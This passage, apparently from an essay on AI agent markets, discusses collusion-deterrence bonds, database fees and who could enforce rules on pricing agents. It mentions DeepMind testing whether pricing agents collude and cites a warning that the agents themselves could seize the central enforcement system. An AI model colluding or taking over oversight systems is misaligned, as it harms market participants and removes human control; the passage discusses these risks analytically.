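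The rules of a market are also political choices. A $24,000 bond might deter collusion, but it could also shut out the smallest gas station. The fee for cluttering a shared database determines which businesses can afford to use it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central system that enforces such rules and turn it against everyone else. A company that ran the market would need more legitimacy than one that only published a test for collusion.

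The technical and political parts of the problem are easier to separate in research than in use. A DeepMind team can find out whether its pricing agents collude without deciding how much inequality a country should accept, and it can publish a protocol that others are free to adopt. Making everyone adopt it takes an institution. For example, the operator of an electricity market could require each utility to keep engineers who can check its agents' plans, as a condition of trading. That would solve the utilities' problem only if they couldn't sell their power elsewhere, and somebody would first have to give the operator the authority to write the rule.
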